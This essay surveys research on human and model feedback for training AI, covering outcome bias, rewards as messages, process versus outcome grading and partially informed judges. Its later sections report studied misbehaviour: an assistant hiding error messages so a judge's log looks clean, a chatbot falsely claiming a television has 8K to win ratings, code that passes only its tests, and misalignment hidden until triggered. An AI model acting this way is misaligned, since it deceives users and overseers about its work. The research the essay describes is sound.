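To find out which theory describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves carried a small penalty. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The prediction error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Roughly speaking, the regret theory gave participants' answers a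 typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing.

This improvement is real but small, and it doesn't show that people ignore luck. Nothing in the van task happened by chance, so good decisions always led to good prospects. The participants evidently cared about where a segment left the van and not only about the points it had collected, but the experiment couldn't show how they would judge a good decision with an unlucky result. Baron and Hershey's participants rated a physician's thinking lower when the patient died, which suggests that results would influence the van participants too. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard and that training or the labelling screen can influence which one they use.

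Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training based on human judgments such as preference labels.) They also separated regret from a theory that had matched it in the van task, which holds that people judge a segment by the reward collected plus the change in the agent's prospects. The two differ when luck is involved. In one example, a van drives into a tunnel that may bring it out on top of a sheep. If the van comes out somewhere useful instead, entering the tunnel looks good judged by its result but bad judged as a decision.

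They tried three ways of getting people to judge by a chosen standard. Showing participants the calculated regret or partial return of each segment worked well, but developers don't have these figures in practice. Training people to apply a standard also worked well, although in a follow-up with a new task it failed for one of the standards, perhaps because participants were tired. Changing only the question had significant effects for some standards in some settings. Developers can therefore influence whether labellers judge decisions or results, but they can't rely on the wording of the question alone. Cushman's experiments also showed that the question affects how much outcomes count, but he compared different judgments, such as wrongness and blame.

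So far these differences matter less for language models than for robots. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most human feedback for language models concerns a single response, and in that case the theories largely agree. The differences should matter more as models carry out longer tasks. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts regret to language models. It builds on *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), which tracks which policy produced each segment. Without that information, a learning algorithm may treat a segment as the work of an ideal agent, or fail to separate the effects of the agent's choices from those of chance.

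Regret also has a weakness, because it measures each action by what an ideal agent could do next. If the quickest route for the van runs along a cliff edge, a judge who imagines perfect driving will prefer it, but the agent may not steer well enough to survive. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that labels of this kind can lead to catastrophically bad policies. In its human study, participants' preferences changed when the researchers primed them with different ideas of what the agent could do, so a label can depend on the judge's beliefs about the agent as well as on what the agent did.

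### Rewards as messages

People who know their feedback will train a system may also give feedback that differs from their own judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that annotators sometimes do this to teach a model the norms they want it to follow. Such feedback may be meant more to instruct the model than to reward it for what it did.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to tell whether a teacher thinks of rewards as messages or as payment. Suppose a woman wants her dog Fido to walk along a path to the house and keep off the flowerbeds, and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he will learn the route. If he just wants biscuits, he will learn to go back and walk the same stretch again, and he may never enter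 the house. The paper calls this a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. A teacher who thought of biscuits as payment would avoid creating such a loop.

In their first experiment, 39 online participants trained a school of 24 cartoon dogs, each of which made one move on a three-by-three grid. Participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). They also said whether a dog would enjoy various mixtures of rewards and punishments, so that the researchers could tell which loops each participant should have recognised as profitable. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one such loop. In one, the dog took three steps along the path and returned to the start through the garden. It earned an average of 1.20 points for this loop, despite trampling the flowers.

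Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with scales that contained only shocks and treats or only scolding and praise, because the first kind might seem like incentives and the second like messages. The results were nearly the same. In one group, 36 of 40 participants created profitable loops, and in the other, 35 of 40 did. About two-fifths of the participants in the original experiment rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. This pattern doesn't fit either theory neatly, but it also creates profitable loops.

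Judging isolated moves by 24 different dogs gave participants little reason to think about loops. Ho and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which people trained a single dog that improved over time, or learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. They concluded that people are strongly biased towards using rewards as messages in these settings too. Other researchers, cited by Abel and colleagues, found that the reward people give depends on the learner's whole policy, not just its latest move. If so, an algorithm that treats human feedback as a Markov reward is based on a false assumption.

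The distinction also matters for the dice player. If the player treats a fine for keeping all the money as a cost, fines will steer it towards the fair die, because that die leads to a fine half as often as the selfish one. If it takes the fine to mean "you chose wrongly", the message is false whenever the fair die comes up selfish, which happens on one in three rolls of that die. Martin and Cushman think people punish accidents because punishment tends to teach, but what it teaches depends on how the learner interprets it.

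Punishment may not even need to make the learner worse off. According to the abstract of *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people expect a punishment that only carries a message to work as well as one that makes the learner worse off, and in some situations they prefer it.

Teachers who can use words do more than evaluate. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people each played ten games in which a teacher sent messages to a learner. Teachers evaluated what the learner had done in 63% of games, described what was good or bad in 34%, and gave instructions in 6%. They tended to start with descriptions that corrected particular mistakes and switch to evaluation as the learner's score improved. In the dice game, a responder who could write to the roller could approve of her choice and complain about the roll in the same message. If the responder can only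 fine her, she can't know whether the fine is for her choice or for the roll.

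## Training language models on results, steps or reasons

Someone who grades a language model can often see more than the result. If a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, the grader might see only whether the tests passed, or also each edit, or also the model's written reasons for the edits.

| The grader sees | A flaw the grader can notice | A flaw the grader can miss |
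|---|---|---|
| The final result | The program fails the tests | The program works only on the tests |
| The steps as well | An edit makes the program recognise the tests | A deliberately damaging edit looks like a slip |
| The stated reasons as well | The model wrote down a plan to fool the tests | The model had a plan that it didn't write down |

Process-based feedback grades the steps a model takes, not only the result. The early comparisons with outcome-based rewards used mathematics problems, where people can mark both the answer and the working.

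### Right answers from faulty working

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on school word problems. For the outcome-based version, they trained the model only on solutions that reached the right answer. For the process-based version, they trained it on solutions written by people or on people's marks for each step. The two versions did about equally well on final answers. One outcome-based model got 23.5% wrong, and its process-based counterpart got 22.3% wrong.

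Among problems with the right final answer, 12.4% of solutions from a model trained on final answers contained a faulty step, compared with 3.8% from a model trained on steps. These rates are noisy. They fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if a mistake counts only when both markers saw it, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if one marker is enough. The model trained on final answers had also never trained on human solutions. Another model, which imitated human solutions before training on final answers, had a rate of 3.7%. So training on final answers did little damage to the working of a model that had already learned good working from people.

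A solution in which two mistakes cancel out is a little like Tom's drive home, because the result doesn't show what went wrong. Training that checks only the final answer gives the solution full reward.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and collected 800,000 marks for individual steps. They trained a reward model on these marks and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent school and competition exams, the reward model trained on steps did so 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for one trained on final answers.

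The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. To save money, they used a large reward model instead of people to supply the labels. Labels for steps still worked best. The large model's labels for whole solutions worked better than an automatic check of the answer, because the model could reject solutions that were right by luck. The experiments used the trained reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so they don't show what happens when a language model is trained against such a reward and learns to exploit its mistakes.

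### Why results are so attractive

A program can check an answer against the key, or run tests on code, as often as a developer likes. Lightman and colleagues knew of no simple way to automate marking steps, so they paid people to do it. Evaluators still rely heavily on results. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) write in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that benchmarks for AI agents mostly score the final outcome rather than the steps that led to it.

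There is also a theoretical argument for training on results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from results is no harder statistically than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". This means the extra data needed may grow as a fixed power of the number of steps, which can still be a lot for long tasks, but not exponentially. Many researchers had assumed that learning from results must be much harder, because a single mark at the end of a long solution doesn't show which step deserved it.

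The same paper shows how to use results to score steps without anyone reading them. Suppose a developer stops a model halfway through a solution and lets it finish many times from there, and it reaches the right answer in 40% of attempts. When the developer does the same from one step later, the model succeeds in 60%. The developer then credits that step with 20 percentage points.

This is useful if the final check measures what the developer wants. Otherwise, the step marks share the check's fault. For example, an edit that makes a program recognise its tests would earn a high mark because it raises the chance of passing them, though a person who read the edit could give it a low mark.

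### Judges who can't see the source

Extra information helps a judge only if it bears on the mistake. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A language model judging this reply alone found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it also had the passages, it identified a price range in one of them.

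On one collection of such cases, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The score averages the share of faulty items a judge catches and the share of good items it leaves alone, so guessing gets 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it scored lower than the cheapest did with it.

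Bad feedback can also make answers worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers after comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any comments, the share rose to 87%. Giving a judge more material didn't always help either. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed most of the precision the judge had gained from the article. Most of the researchers' numerical predictions failed, so these measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them.

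### A clean log

A judge who sees only part of the evidence makes mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the judge reads a log. The assistant can add a short command that hides error messages. If the installation works, the log shows a success whether or not the assistant added the command. If it fails and the assistant has hidden the error, the log shows nothing, and the judge can't tell whether the assistant failed or never tried.

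To see what training would do, take an invented example in which the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, no attempt 0, and a hidden failure −6 because the user finds out later. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, the judge will value that log at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

| | Installation works | Installation fails | Average |
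|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left visible | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Errors hidden, as the judge sees it | 6 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Errors hidden, in fact | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Training on this judge's preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is worse for the user than leaving them visible. The judge would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds to prefer an honest response.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes the judge overestimate it by more than the judge would overestimate the best policy, and it looks better as a result. They also describe an opposite problem, overjustification, in which a model gives up something of real value so that the judge won't underestimate it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

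They prove that at least one of these problems must appear when a policy that looks best to the judge isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to him. The proof assumes that a given situation always looks the same to the judge, that he tends to prefer whatever seems more valuable given what he believes, and that the training method treats him as if he saw everything.

A failed installation can be pure bad luck, and in another example from Lang and colleagues, policies learn to "hide bad luck" that they had no control over. The dice game didn't reveal this drawback of judging by results, because the roller couldn't conceal her roll. If the judge could see the commands and graded the attempt, an honest failure wouldn't lower the assistant's grade, so the assistant would have no reason to hide it.

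When the judge can't see more, a developer might correct for what the judge is likely to infer. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple cases where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best policy in three of them, though in one of those three it did so by luck. The correction requires knowing the judge's beliefs, and sometimes even that isn't enough, because judges with quite different goals would give identical labels.

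### The television without 8K

Sometimes raters lack evidence because they judge an answer before seeing its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students. In the shopping task, the chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the customer can't. If a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and rates the advice before the television arrives, the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely saying that the television has 8K.

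In their experiments, training on immediate ratings encouraged this. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' real benefit fell. The researchers then delayed the feedback from the judge, a language model standing in for a customer. A language model first simulated what the customer would do and what would happen afterwards, and then the judge compared the conversations.

The method's main advantage is that the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the product. A judge who has to predict the future relies partly on what the chatbot told him, so the chatbot can improve its rating by distorting his prediction. A simulation of the television, even an inaccurate one, doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims the television can do.

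Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement, and buyers could return their purchase. The researchers scored each participant's benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid for buying a suitable one.

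| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were equally pleasant to deal with, so a developer could not have told from immediate ratings which one was cheating its customers. The result comes from small models and from choices whose consequences are easy to simulate, because a product either has the required feature or it doesn't. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues accept that complicated cases would need a different kind of simulation.

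### When the result is news

Liang and colleagues want judges to see consequences. This is compatible with Baron and Hershey's finding that consequences distort judgment, because the judges started with different information. Baron and Hershey's students already knew the risk of the operation, but the shopper doesn't know what is in the chatbot's table. When the television arrives without 8K, he learns that the chatbot had made a false claim.

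Suppose instead that the table doesn't give the resolution, as happened with some features in these experiments. An honest chatbot tells the customer so, and he buys the television anyway. If it lacks 8K, a rating based on the result would count against good advice. As with the fair die, the luck would tend to average out over many customers, but a judge who could read both the table and the conversation would do better to grade the advice before the television arrives.

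Simulation has an advantage over real life that Liang and colleagues don't use. A developer can simulate the same purchase twenty times and show the judge all the results. The judge would then see how risky the advice was, instead of how one customer happened to fare. This resembles showing people both endings of the flood story.

The consequences also have to be ones the model can't disguise. The judge in the installation example was supposed to use the log to find out what had happened, but the assistant controlled what appeared in it.

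### Asking for the cheat

A developer who wants to grade a model's motives could try to reward its stated reasoning. Developers hesitate to do this because a model might learn to write whatever graders like to read, which would make its reasoning worse evidence of what it is doing. OpenAI tries to avoid it but did it by accident in some of its recent training. Outside reviewers at Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* includes an assessment of the evidence that this training hadn't made the models harder to monitor. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out.)

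Another approach changes the requests in the training examples but not the responses. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on examples of unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the tests it was given but fails on other inputs. Normally a model trained on these examples will later write such code even when the user wants a program that works. The researchers changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for code that works only on the tests. Models trained with these prompts were less likely to cheat when nobody had asked them to.

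This seems to support the idea that training reinforces a reason along with an act. A model that writes code only to pass the tests is cheating if the user wants a working program, but following instructions if the user asked for such code. If training strengthened only the act, the prompt shouldn't matter.

A simpler explanation, though, doesn't require the model to have a motive. When the prompt already makes the model write such code, the model needs to change less to match the examples. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection afterwards, as this explanation predicts.

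The model may also have learned to cheat only after a certain instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that restoring the training prompt, or something close to it, can bring the bad behaviour back. That paper is concerned with a wider problem, which is that training a model on a narrow fault such as insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common remedies can leave such misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

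The same act had different effects when the request was different, so the model learned more than the act, but the experiments don't show that it learned a reason. A person who has permission to do something usually understands why the permission matters and would recognise situations in which it doesn't apply. To find out whether a model does, researchers would have to vary the permission, for example by having it come from someone with no right to give it. Wichers and colleagues' main example also used training by imitation, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a model finds the cheat itself and is rewarded for it.

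### Do model graders fall for luck?

Human labellers are prone to outcome bias, which appeared again in responses to the story of the heart operation in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of answers from over 2,000 people. Replacing the labellers with language models wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people.

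A model grader that checks the facts for itself can still reach the wrong verdict if it is given other misleading information. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database after an agent had moved it and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. After reading a false warning attributed to an expert, the judge still failed the agent, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. The misleading information in this example was a warning, though, not an outcome.

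Nakayashiki's own experiment is closer to the question of luck, although it tested the lessons models write for themselves, not the grades they give. Some agents write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. In each of 256 invented tasks, a model could use either of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the most revealing condition, an agent had sensibly picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson about this run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the lesson and a report of the failure, and picked a tool.

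Averaged over 11 models, the new session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, it did so only 0.4% of the time, although it had still read about the same failure. So the errors came mostly from turning the bad luck into advice, rather than from just reading about it.

Some of those choices may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log left out whether one failure made another more likely, so a recent failure could be a sign that the tool was broken. The lessons added about 18 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 4 where the log described failures as independent. Bad luck clearly affected the next choice in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The effect was small in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

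The instruction for writing lessons seems to have caused part of the problem. After a failure, the model had to propose ways to recover, which suggests that something needs fixing. Nakayashiki added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand, and the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with an instruction that was the same after success and failure and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change.

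A researcher could use the same materials to test graders directly by showing a model the log and the agent's choice, varying only whether the tool worked, and asking how good the choice was. If the log shows that failures are independent, the grade should be the same whether or not the tool worked.
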